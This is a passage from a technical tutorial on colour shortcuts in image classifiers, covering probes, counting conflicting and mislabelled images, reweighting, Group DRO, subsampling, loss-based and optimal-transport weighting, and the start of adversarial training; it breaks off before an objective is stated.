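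When colour and shape both predicted the class perfectly, colour was almost perfectly readable from the trained AlexNet, but shape was much less so. In two of the three layers probed, shape was even harder to read than in the untrained network, and the same was true of ResNet-50's final features. A network with a colour shortcut can therefore lose information about shape that it had before training.

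Conflicting images seem to prevent much of this loss. In another experiment, only one property determined the class, and a second matched it in 10% to 90% of images. The property that determined the class always became easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. But even at 90%, the two properties conflicted in about 490 of the 4,900 training images. The tissue set has only 16 conflicting images, so its classifier may behave more like those in the first experiment.

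A linear probe may also do poorly because the information is present in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with a small network that classified 32-bit strings instead of images. One feature was easy to compute, and the other was a harder, non-linear combination of bits that matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on it. Probes with a hidden layer recovered the neglected feature only slightly better than linear ones. Probes could still read single bits with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some information about the individual bits but not their combination. Image networks may behave differently, but this result makes it risky to assume that shape information is present whenever a linear probe fails to find it.

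The probe's accuracy is best compared with that of a probe on an untrained copy of the network and with the ceiling. If it is close to the ceiling, retraining only the last layer may be enough. If it is no better than on the untrained copy, the developer probably needs a remedy that changes the features themselves. Training the probe takes many images, because an 18-layer residual network has 512 features and a linear classifier with that many can fit 32 images perfectly by chance. Randomly recoloured images can supply the extra examples. The probe's accuracy should be measured on images not used to train it.

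### Counting the conflicting images

Conflicting images must be counted separately for each class, because the total can hide a shortage in one class. In the asymmetric version of the tissue data, only the tumour class is short of conflicting images, with eight among its 400 training images.

The count matters because remedies differ in which groups must contain images. As Delzer and Bender explain, methods that balance or reweight the groups need images in every group. Methods that remove a colour direction from the features need at least one class that contains both colours to estimate that direction. Their expert-based remedy works even with empty groups, because it generates the missing images and the expert labels them.

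Some apparently conflicting images are only mislabelled. A pink patch of healthy tissue becomes a "pink tumour" if someone enters the wrong label. Suppose that colour goes with the true class in a share p of images and that a share ε of the labels is wrong, at random. The share of apparently conflicting images that are really mislabelled aligned images is then

pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

With p = 0.98 and ε = 0.01, this is one third, so eight of the about 24 apparently conflicting images among the 800 in the tissue set would be mislabelled. With ε = 0.02, half would be mislabelled. An error rate that hardly matters for the whole dataset can badly corrupt the small groups on which a remedy depends. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that mislabelled images also tend to have high losses,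 so methods that use loss to find conflicting images select mislabelled ones too.

The noisy digits follow a different pattern because their colours depend on the final label. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) uses the same construction, with 30,000 images in each of its two training sets. Of these 60,000 images, 9,000 are conflicting, and 2,250 of those have a label that contradicts the digit. The other 6,750 conflicting images, whose labels match the digit, are far more than most medical datasets would contain. In a small dataset, an expert can recheck every apparently conflicting image, which for the tissue data would mean about two dozen patches.

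### Where colour is legitimate evidence

Removing colour is a mistake if the task requires colour information. In a fruit classifier, red is valid evidence that a tomato is ripe, but it becomes a shortcut for telling apples from pears if most apples in the training set are red. Delzer and Bender note that the same property can be a shortcut for one class and part of a sound decision for another, and that a method which removes it for all classes at once can't treat these cases differently.

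The recolouring test alone can't show whether the classifier is wrong to use colour, because turning a ripe tomato green may change the correct answer. A subject expert has to decide for each class whether changing only the colour would change the correct label. It would change if blond hair were recoloured, but not if a tissue slide had a different colour cast.

The ceiling can be measured with a network trained on colour-balanced data or with one trained on greyscale images. If the first does clearly better on some class, colour probably carries information about that class beyond the shortcut. In tissue images, that information could be the contrast between purple nuclei and their pink surroundings. The comparison is impossible where colour defines the class, as with blond and black hair, because the data can't be colour-balanced. A remedy then has to target something narrower than colour,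 such as the tint of the lighting.

### Other shortcuts behind colour

Removing colour may lead the classifier to use another shortcut. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from a set of equally predictive cues, their networks relied on scale instead. Delzer and Bender treat one shortcut at a time but acknowledge that several can be active at once.

The greyscale network from the first measurement can help reveal other shortcuts. Its accuracy on the balanced test set, split by hospital and diagnosis, shows whether it is still much less accurate on patches from the "wrong" hospital for their class. If so, it is probably using another difference between the hospitals, such as contrast or sharpness. The measured ceiling would then be too low as well, because the network used to measure it relies on a shortcut.

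*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists candidate shortcuts before any training. A vision-language model writes keywords for each image, and the method keeps those that make a class more likely than it is across the whole dataset. It then ranks them by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a keyword applies reduces uncertainty about the class. With two equally common classes, that uncertainty is one bit. In the tissue data, the colour cast would remove 0.86 bits. If ten of the 800 images had a black bar and all ten showed healthy tissue, the bar would remove only 0.013 bits.

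BiasEdit keeps only the top keyword for each class, so a developer looking for a second shortcut has to read further down the keyword list. Legitimate features will appear there too, since the method excludes only the class name. The list may also omit a faint colour cast. A developer can use the list to choose what to test, but it can't show that a network uses any of the listed features.

### Variation between training runs

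Two networks with the same architecture and data can end up with different accuracies because training starts from random weights and usually presents the images in random order. A number called the *seed* sets this randomness. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the standard deviation over ten runs was 0.6 percentage points for standard training, 0.4 for the greyscale networks and 2.5 for networks trained with the penalty. The greyscale networks also had to rely on shape, so the larger spread probably comes from the penalty rather than from difficulty with shape.

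This variation also affects the recovered share. A standard deviation of 2.5 points is 4.5% of the 55.9-point gap, so a single run could easily have given a share of 85% or 94% instead of 89%. If two remedies vary this much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a five-point lead could be due to chance. Averaging ten runs of each remedy reduces the standard error of each mean to about 0.8 points.

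For each dataset, Delzer and Bender applied every remedy to the same biased network. This makes the comparison fair for those networks, but a different starting network might have changed the ranking. The diagnosis also needs repeating across seeds, because the flip rate and the probe's accuracy can vary between them.

### When every training image is aligned

The training set may contain no images on which colour and shape predict different labels. Suppose the digits have no label noise, every digit from 0 to 4 is green, and every other digit is red. The colour rule and the shape rule are then both correct on every training image, so both have zero error however the images are weighted. Validation images from the same source can't separate the rules either.

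*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes this situation with the *ε-optimal set*, which contains every classifier whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most ε. The colour rule and the shape rule both belong to it, even when ε is zero. Standard training returns one member of the set, usually the wrong one because colour is simple. Two remedies designed for milder shortcuts did not help. When Lee and colleagues removed all conflicting images from three benchmarks, existing methods had worst-group accuracy below random guessing in some cases.

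Choosing between the rules therefore requires information from outside the training set. The developer may know that colour is irrelevant, which justifies recolouring the images. The information may also come from an expert's judgement of generated images, or from a few labelled images taken where the usual link between colour and class does not hold. A pretrained model is another source. Seo and colleagues use an image-editing model to create the missing combinations of colour and class, and report good results even when the two are aligned in every original image. With label noise, the training data would favour the colour rule if colour followed the noisy label perfectly. The colour rule would then make no training errors, while the shape rule would be wrong on a quarter of the images.

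### Training two rules and choosing one

The method of Lee and colleagues, also called Diversify and Disambiguate, learns several rules first and chooses between them afterwards. It needs a set of unlabelled images in which colour and class are not completely tied together. The network has a shared body and two or more *heads*, which are separate output layers that each make their own prediction. Training minimises

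Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

The first term is the usual loss of each head fᵢ on the labelled images. The second is the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads on the unlabelled images. The third compares how often a head predicts each class on the unlabelled images with the expected class frequencies p(y), which stops the head from giving them all the same label. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

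Mutual information works better here than a simple reward for disagreement. On unlabelled digits with equal numbers of all four combinations of colour and shape, two heads that both use colour have a mutual information of one bit, because each prediction determines the other. This is true even if they give opposite answers on every image, since both still depend on colour. The mutual information falls to zero when one head uses colour and the other uses shape.

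The result of this calculation also depends on how many of the unlabelled images are aligned. If 90% of them were, the colour rule and the shape rule would agree on 90%, and their mutual information would be 0.53 bits. The penalty would then push the heads to disagree more often than the two rules do, which could move the heads away from both rules. If all the unlabelled images were aligned, they would contain no information about how the rules differ.

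To choose a head, the developer labels a few of the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that is most often right. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments, but one was enough in a task that placed a handwritten digit next to a photograph. In that task, the developer could also use a heatmap to identify the right head without new labels, because the two cues occupied different halves of the image, unlike colour and shape in the coloured digits.

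The method's clearest result comes from photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, with a training set that showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two ordinary networks and 36.0% for using the extra labels to choose between two such networks. The labels helped little in that choice, presumably because both networks had learned the background. With four labels, the method also beat two fine-tuning methods that had 128, although those methods did not use the unlabelled images.

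The method did less well on the CelebA faces with some conflicting images in the training set. With group labels available for tuning, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, against 81.1% for a method that gives extra weight to misclassified images. With tuning on average accuracy instead, the reweighting method fell to 40.6%, while the first method stayed at 55.0%. On the Camelyon17 tissue benchmark, with unlabelled images from a hospital outside the training set, the first method reached 90.4%, with a spread of 1.8 points across runs. The best of five other methods that used unlabelled images reached 86.7%, and the five had spreads of 1.7 to 9.2 points.

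The method also needs both the colour rule and the shape rule to fit the training data well. In the original noisy digits, shape fits the training labels less well than colour, so a head that used shape would do worse on the first term of the objective.

### Which remedies remain

The measurements narrow the choice as follows.

| Finding | Remedies it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The ceiling is low | No debiasing method; more images, cleaner labels or a different network |
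| The ceiling is high and a probe can read shape from the features | All of them, including cheap ones such as retraining the last layer or removing a colour direction |
| The ceiling is high but the probe can't read shape | Those that change the features: reweighting the images, penalising colour information or changing the colours during training |
| Every class has hundreds of correctly labelled conflicting images | All of them |
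| Every class has only a handful | Mainly recolouring or generating images; reweighting and last-layer retraining may overfit |
| Many apparently conflicting images are mislabelled | Any that suit the number left after relabelling; until then, none that select images by their loss |
| One class has both colours and the other has only one | Recolouring, or removing a colour direction estimated from the class with both |
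| No class has conflicting images, but colour is irrelevant and easy to change | Recolouring or greyscale training |
| No class has conflicting images, but unlabelled images with other combinations exist | Diversify and Disambiguate, with a few new labels |
| Colour is legitimate evidence for some classes | Correcting only the colour cast, or correcting only the other classes |
| Another shortcut stands behind colour | Those that can treat both shortcuts together |
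| The gain is no larger than the variation between seeds | No choice yet; more training runs |

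## Reweighting the training images

Reweighting changes how much each image counts in the average loss, but leaves the images themselves unchanged. With suitable weights, colour stops predicting the label, as long as the training set contains some images whose colour conflicts with the usual colour for their label. If the developer has colour labels, a short formula gives the weights.

### Weights that separate colour from label

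For an image with class label y and colour label c, the weight is

w(y, c) = P(y)P(c) / P(y, c).

Each training image's weight is the share of images that would have its label and colour if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually have them. Images with overrepresented combinations therefore get a weight below 1, and those with underrepresented combinations get a weight above 1.

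In the pooled noisy digits, each label and each colour covers half the images, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all four groups. Each aligned group holds 42.5% of the images and gets a weight of 0.25/0.425 = 0.59. Each conflicting group holds 7.5% and gets a weight of 0.25/0.075 = 3.33. The weights change the four cases as follows.

| Case | Share in training | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
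| Colour and shape both point to the label | 63.75% | 0.59 | 37.5% |
| Only colour points to the label | 21.25% | 0.59 | 12.5% |
| Only shape points to the label | 11.25% | 3.33 | 37.5% |
| Neither points to the label | 3.75% | 3.33 | 12.5% |

On the weighted data, a classifier that uses only colour is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, while one that uses only shape is still right 75% of the time. Before weighting, colour added 1.73 to the log-odds of the class it indicates. The weights cancel this exactly because each conflicting image now counts 5.67 times as much as an aligned one, and ln 5.67 = 1.73.

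The weights can be less precise than this. In these digits, the most accurate classifier follows shape whenever shape and colour disagree, as long as a conflicting image counts between 1.9 and 17 times as much as an aligned one. Below 1.9, colour is still the stronger cue. Above 17, the conflicting images carry so much weight that the most accurate classifier would use colour in reverse. This tolerance helps methods that can only estimate the weights.

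*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) derives a closely related weight, 1/P(y|c), which equals w(y, c)/P(y). The two weights differ only by a constant factor when the classes are equally common. Otherwise, 1/P(y|c) also equalises the class frequencies, whereas w(y, c) preserves them. Do and colleagues relate their weight to inverse probability weighting, which statisticians use to estimate the effect of a treatment when another factor influences who receives it. Here shape corresponds to the treatment and colour to the other factor.

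The developer can either multiply each image's loss by its weight or draw images with probabilities proportional to the weights. The two are equivalent on average, but Do and colleagues often got better results from weighting the loss. They think this is because sampling makes the training data less varied by repeating rare images and leaving out common ones. Because very large weights can make training unstable, Do and colleagues rescale the weights to a maximum of 10. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) chose sampling because an earlier study had found it more effective.

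### The cost in effective data

Weighting makes the average loss depend more heavily on fewer images. Suppose that the loss of a fixed classifier varies between images with variance σ². A plain average over n images then has variance σ²/n, and a weighted average has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted images that would give the same variance:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

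The weights w(y, c) average 1 over the training set, so n_eff/n is simply 1 divided by the average squared weight. With two balanced classes and two colours, a share p of the images has weight 1/(2p) and a share 1 − p has weight 1/(2(1 − p)). The average squared weight is

1/(4p) + 1/(4(1 − p)) = 1/(4p(1 − p)),

and therefore n_eff/n = 4p(1 − p). At p = 0.85 this is 0.51, so 60,000 digits give an estimate about as precise as 30,600 equally weighted ones would. At p = 0.98, as in the symmetric tissue data, it is 0.078, which leaves 63 of the 800 images.

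The loss of effective sample size is much larger with ten classes that each have their own colour. Suppose the conflicting images are spread evenly over the nine other colours. Each aligned group then makes up p/10 of the data and each conflicting group (1 − p)/90, so their weights are 1/(10p) and 0.9/(1 − p). The average squared weight is 1/(100p) + 0.81/(1 − p). At p = 0.995 this is about 162, so n_eff/n is about 0.6%, or about 370 of 60,000 images. Only 300 of the images are conflicting, but each has a weight of 180, so they carry 90% of the total weight.

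A single effective sample size for the whole dataset can also be too reassuring. In the asymmetric tissue data, where only tumour images are short of conflicting examples, it is about 310 of 800, but everything the network can learn about tumours in the rare colour comes from eight images, each with a weight of 13. However, the effective sample size measures the precision of an average and does not limit what a network can learn. Aligned images with low weights still provide examples of strokes or cells.

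### Why weights fade in large networks

Image weights determine which training images a small model gets wrong when it cannot fit them all, but a large network may classify every training image correctly whatever the weights. To test the effect of weights in that case, Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs. They used 5,000 training images of each and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the share of test images that the network classified as dogs depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights they tried.

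The image weights also had little effect on which images the networks classified as dogs. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights but different seeds. Each of the 17 models' answers was a majority vote over nine seeds, which raises the first figure by removing some random disagreement. Even so, changing the weights by a factor of hundreds mattered no more than one would expect from changing the seed.

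The explanation starts from earlier theory on linear classifiers. Once a classifier separates the training data perfectly, scaling up its scores always reduces the usual cross-entropy loss further, so its parameters keep growing. Its decision boundary, however, approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. That boundary depends on the points' positions, not on how they are weighted.

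The same effect appears in the loss of a single image. The *margin* m is the score of the correct class minus that of the other class. Once m is large, the loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by 5.67, the ratio of the weights in the noisy digits, gives e^(−(m − 1.73)), which is the loss of an image whose margin is 1.73 smaller. That difference is large when margins are around 2, but it is less than 2% of a margin of 100. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later analysed formally how the effect of weights fades, using margins and the kinds of solution that gradient descent tends to reach.

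Networks with a colour shortcut can easily reach this state. Delzer and Bender's tissue classifier fitted even its 16 conflicting training images, so weighting the images would probably have had little effect by the end of training.

Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. It stops the scores from growing without limit, so a difference of 1.73 still matters. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not limit the scores and did not help. In a residual network, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 passes, but the effect disappeared when they removed batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. They could not fully explain this.

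Stopping early also works, because the weights influence the network before it has fitted all the training data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model with extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to stabilise, whereas people usually fine-tune such models for three or four. However, the effect of the weights then depends on when training stops or on the strength of the weight decay. Byrd and Lipton object that neither setting is obviously connected to the weights, and that nobody has a principled way to choose either.

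### Group DRO

The weights so far depend only on the size of each group, but a small group is not always a difficult one. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training according to the losses. It looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ).

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a number q_g for each group, with all of them adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

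1. Pick a group g at random, draw an image from it and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide every group's q by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network's parameters by −η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, which is an ordinary gradient step multiplied by q_g.

Suppose that each of the four groups of digits starts with a weight q of 0.25, that η_q is 0.1, and that the algorithm draws a green digit with label 1 whose loss is 2. The algorithm multiplies the q of that digit's group by e^0.2 = 1.22. After rescaling, that group's q is 0.289 and the other three are 0.237. An aligned image with a loss of 0.1 would have raised its group's q only to 0.252. If these losses stayed the same and the algorithm drew each group ten times, the conflicting group would end up with 6.7 times the weight of the aligned one.

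An older version of the algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The gradual update avoids this and adds less than 5% to the running time. They also proved that if the loss were a convex function of the parameters, some set of fixed weights would lead to the same solution. A neural network's loss is not convex, so such weights may not exist.

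The effect of the weights fades under group DRO too, because a network with almost no loss on any training image also has almost no loss in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with a pretrained ResNet-50 on two image sets whose shortcuts are not colours. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the land or water background onto which each bird is pasted, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the CelebA faces, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

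| Training settings | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, until convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, all four networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly, even in their worst group. Under these settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA but helped on Waterbirds. The second row shows results with the weight decay coefficient raised from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which prevented the networks from fitting every training image.

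Regularisation by itself lowered the accuracy of standard training in the worst group. A network that has to make some errors can keep its average loss low by making them in a small group. Group DRO prevents this because errors in a small group raise the loss it minimises as much as errors in a large one.

Fixed weights achieved most of Group DRO's gain on two image datasets once Sagawa and colleagues had tuned the weight decay and stopping time for each method. Sampling all groups at the same rate raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. This was about 87% of the improvement from Group DRO, which reached 91.4% and 88.9%. On a language task, however, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below standard training at 66.4%, while Group DRO scored 77.7%. With equal sampling, the network seems to have put too much emphasis on one rare group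 in that task, at the expense of the others.

Small groups also tend to show a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In the Waterbirds network with strong weight decay, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

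All of this tuning relied on worst-group accuracy in a validation set with group labels. The tissue data has only two validation images in each conflicting group, too few for a developer to choose a weight decay coefficient or a stopping time this way.

### Subsampling

*Subsampling* discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Unlike weighting, it changes which images the network has to fit. If half of the remaining images are conflicting, the network can no longer fit them by classifying nearly all of them by colour and memorising a few exceptions.

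Byrd and Lipton compared loss weighting and subsampling indirectly. When they removed part of one class from the training set, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss did not correct this. They concluded that subsampling could replace weighting if the training set is large enough. Their experiments tested unequal classes rather than a shortcut, so they support using subsampling against a colour shortcut only by analogy.

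Subsampling also loses more data than weighting. With two balanced classes, it keeps a fraction 2(1 − p) of the images. For 10,000 noisy digits, it keeps 750 from each group, or 3,000 in total, compared with an effective sample size of 5,100 after weighting. For the tissue data, it keeps 32 images, compared with an effective sample size of 63. At high alignment rates, the number of images kept is about half the effective sample size after weighting.

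Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, compared random, reweighted and balanced subsets of coloured digits. Each digit had a majority colour, shared by 0%, 75%, 95% or 99% of its images, and the subsets ranged from 100 to 50,000 images. The stronger the bias, the more balancing improved accuracy over random selection. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

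The design also shows the limits of balancing. If 99% of 50,000 digits have the majority colours, only 500 have another colour, so a subset with equal numbers of both kinds can contain at most 1,000 distinct images. Wilson and colleagues filled larger subsets with altered copies of the minority images, and a subset of 50,000 would need about 50 versions of each. With ten classes, colour also remains informative after balancing, because the majority colour would still identify the class in half of the images, against one in ten by chance. Shape would still be the better cue, provided the labels are correct.

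### Inferring the weights without colour labels

Many training sets have no colour labels, so several methods estimate the weights from the behaviour of a biased network, on the assumption that conflicting images are hard for it to classify and aligned ones are easy.

*Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased. The biased network's loss on an image is (1 − rᵃ)/a, where r is the probability it assigns to the correct label and a is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is rᵃ times that of the usual cross-entropy. With a = 0.7, an image on which the network is already 90% confident in the correct label has 4.7 times the weight of one on which it is 10% confident. This strengthens the first rule the network finds, because images that fit the rule count more and more.

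The second network trains with the usual loss, but each image has a weight based on its *relative difficulty*:

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B is the image's cross-entropy loss in the biased network and L_D is its loss in the second network. Suppose that the second network gives the correct label a probability of 60% on two images. The biased network gives it 95% on the aligned image and 5% on the conflicting one. The weights are then 0.09 and 0.85, so the conflicting image counts more than nine times as much.

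Do and colleagues train their biased network with the same loss, but finish training it before they start the second network. If the biased network uses only colour, the probability it gives to the label approximates P(y|c), and the inverse of that probability approximates the weight they derived. They cap the inverse so that one very confident mistake cannot dominate training. They start with equal weights and change them gradually, because a network that starts with tiny weights on most images learns slowly.

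On digits with coloured backgrounds, they obtained the following test accuracies.

| Conflicting training images | Standard training | *Learning from Failure* | Do and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80.2% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| 1% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 97.2% |
| 5% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 98.6% |

Another method in the comparison, PGD, did slightly better still in all three rows. The gains are large only when conflicting images are very rare, since standard training already reached 97.0% accuracy when 5% of the images were conflicting. Clean digits are also an easy case. On photographs of objects, with a type of image corruption as the shortcut and 0.5% conflicting images, standard training reached 28.0%, *Learning from Failure* 42.0% and the weights of Do and colleagues 45.8%.

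Just Train Twice replaces continuous weights with a list of errors. The developer trains a standard network, lists the training images it misclassifies, then trains a second network with extra copies of those images added to the training set. In the noisy digits, a first network that used only colour would misclassify exactly the 15% of images that are conflicting. The first training run has to stop before the network memorises the conflicting images, or the list will be empty, as it would have been for the fully trained tissue classifier.

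Just Train Twice still needs group labels in the validation set to choose settings such as how many copies to make of each misclassified image. Lee and colleagues compared their own method on CelebA with a reweighting method of this type, whose worst-group accuracy halved when it was tuned using average accuracy instead of group labels.

### The assumption that colour comes first

These methods all assume that the biased network learns colour before shape. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of this for a simplified model of very wide networks. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and of the legitimate feature. If

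β_s(2p − 1) > β_c,

there is an early period of training in which every aligned image has an expected loss below ln 2 and every conflicting image has one above it. A loss of ln 2 corresponds to a probability of 50%, so during this period the errors coincide with the conflicting images.

For the condition to hold, colour must be at least 1.43 times as strong as shape when p = 0.85, but only 1.04 times as strong when p = 0.98. The theorem does not establish how strong colour is in a real image or how long the period lasts.

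*Learning from Failure* also tests its method on colours made harder to recognise by adding random noise to each digit's colour. The method clearly outperformed standard training at all four noise levels, which suggests that the assumption does not require perfectly uniform colours. A faint cast over complicated tissue could still be harder to learn than some sign of cancer. The biased network would then use both, and its errors would include images that are difficult for medical reasons. A developer with even a few colour labels can check for this by comparing the weights of known aligned and conflicting images.

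Fazla and Hashemi point out that using a single loss for each image also mixes the difficulty of the shortcut with that of the legitimate feature, so a common bird on an unusual background can look harder than an unusual bird on a common one. Their method separates the two by training in stages. It first trains a biased network, giving more weight after each pass to the images with the lowest losses. It then freezes this network and trains another, adding the biased network's log-probabilities to the new network's scores. Because the combined output already includes the shortcut's predictions, the new network mainly has to learn the rest.

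Adding up each image's losses over the passes of each stage gives one score for the shortcut and another for the legitimate feature. The method uses both scores to select a small training set for a standard network. Selecting 10% of the Waterbirds data this way raised the worst-group accuracy of standard training by 11.33%. The full set contains 240 conflicting images, so they can make up at most about half of the roughly 480 selected. Computing the scores requires two extra networks but no group labels.

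### When mislabelled images look like conflicting ones

Methods that select images with high losses or errors also select mislabelled images. Accurate colour labels do not prevent this, since a mislabelled aligned image still ends up in a conflicting group. With 2% wrong labels in the symmetric tissue data, half of the apparently conflicting images are mislabelled. Weighting gives the apparently conflicting groups half the total weight, so a quarter of the total falls on mislabelled images.

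The noisy digits do not have this problem, because their colours depend on the final label and weighting leaves the share of wrong labels at 25%. Good results on this dataset are therefore weak evidence of robustness to ordinary labelling mistakes.

Jo and colleagues compared methods on Waterbirds after randomly flipping a share of the training labels. The methods included END, which uses a network's uncertainty to choose which images to repeat; KNN-RAD, which corrects labels by comparing each image with its neighbours before retraining the last layer; and their own method, POTER. The worst-group accuracies were as follows.

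| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

The figures for Just Train Twice and END come from an earlier paper, so small differences from the other rows may reflect a different setup. The collapse of Just Train Twice is too large to explain that way. With 30% noise, three labels are wrong for every seven that are correct. If the first network misclassifies all the mislabelled images and each appears three times in the new training set, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by nine to seven. The second network may then learn some labels in reverse. The worst-group figure is not enough to confirm this, because a network that relied entirely on the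 background would score just as badly.

Label noise harms group DRO because the groups differ so much in size. Flipping 10% of the labels mislabels about 350 landbirds on land as waterbirds, while the group of waterbirds on land has only 56 genuine members. If the algorithm forms its groups from the noisy labels, 87% of the images in that group are mislabelled, and the algorithm keeps increasing the group's weight because the network cannot fit it.

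### Weights from optimal transport

POTER compares the training images with a reference set, taken from validation images with correct class and group labels, instead of using losses to find conflicting images. In most experiments, Jo and colleagues use only conflicting images as the reference. When labels are wrong at random throughout the training set, they use equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images in each class.

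A pretrained ResNet-50 first converts every image to features. Within each class, the method then finds the way to move a unit of mass from the training images to the reference images that minimises the total squared distance between their features, weighted by the mass moved. Solving this *optimal transport* problem gives each training image i a number fᵢ, called a dual potential, which measures how much the minimum total would rise if that image had slightly more mass. Images far from the reference set, or in a region with too many training images, have a high fᵢ. The weight of each image is proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are. The developer then equalises the total weight of the classes, caps the largest weights and trains a single network.

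This helps with wrong labels. For example, if a landbird on land is labelled "waterbird", its loss would be high, but the method compares it with real waterbirds on land and gives it a low weight because its features differ from theirs.

On noisy digits with an alignment rate of 0.8, the formula for w(y, c) gives weights of 0.63 for aligned images and 2.5 for conflicting ones. POTER produced similar weights without colour labels for the training set, averaging 0.68 and 0.78 for the two aligned groups and 1.91 and 2.22 for the two conflicting groups. With POTER's weights, colour still agrees with the label in about 59% of the data, but shape agrees in 75%, so the most accurate classifier follows shape. Its worst-group accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 73.1% for Group DRO, 67.3% for Just Train Twice and 3.4% for standard training.

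In a separate test without label noise, Jo and colleagues reduced the share of conflicting digits from 20% to 1%, and POTER's worst-group accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.1%. They ran no other method in this test, so the result does not show how much of that accuracy is due to the weights.

Transport weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 76.7% for weights based on each image's distance to its nearest reference images. With distance weights, many training images can be close to the same few reference images and all get high weights. In the transport problem, each reference image can take only a fixed amount of mass, so training images in crowded regions get lower weights.

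POTER was also more robust when the wrong labels were concentrated in the conflicting groups. With 60% of the labels in those groups flipped, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.3%, against 7.5% for KNN-RAD. A method that corrects an image's label using its neighbours' labels is likely to fail in this case, because most of the neighbours from the same group are mislabelled too.

The main weakness is the reference set. For Waterbirds it contained 599 conflicting images, compared with 240 in the whole training set. For the digits, the validation set held 10,000 images with balanced colours, which could be enough to train a reasonable shape classifier directly. Jo and colleagues did get 89.8% on Waterbirds with only about 60 reference images, although they still had the full validation set for choosing settings. They leave open what to do when a group is missing from the validation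 set. In the tissue data, the reference set would consist of four conflicting images, and the weights would help only if the pretrained features captured a difference in staining.

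## Adversarial training and other penalties on colour information

The methods in this section act on the network's features, whereas reweighting acts on the training images. Most of them add a penalty to the loss when an image's colour can be recovered from its features, or when the prediction depends on a cue whose link to the label is unstable. One instead gives the network the colour directly.

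### Gradient reversal

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the standard technique. Its purpose was to make a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic pictures, work on another kind. The network adds a third part to the usual feature extractor and label predictor. This part, the *adversary*, is trained to predict the kind of image from the features. To treat a colour shortcut, a developer trains the adversary to predict the colour label instead.

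Let L_y be the loss on the class labels and L_c the adversary's loss on the colour labels. The objective is

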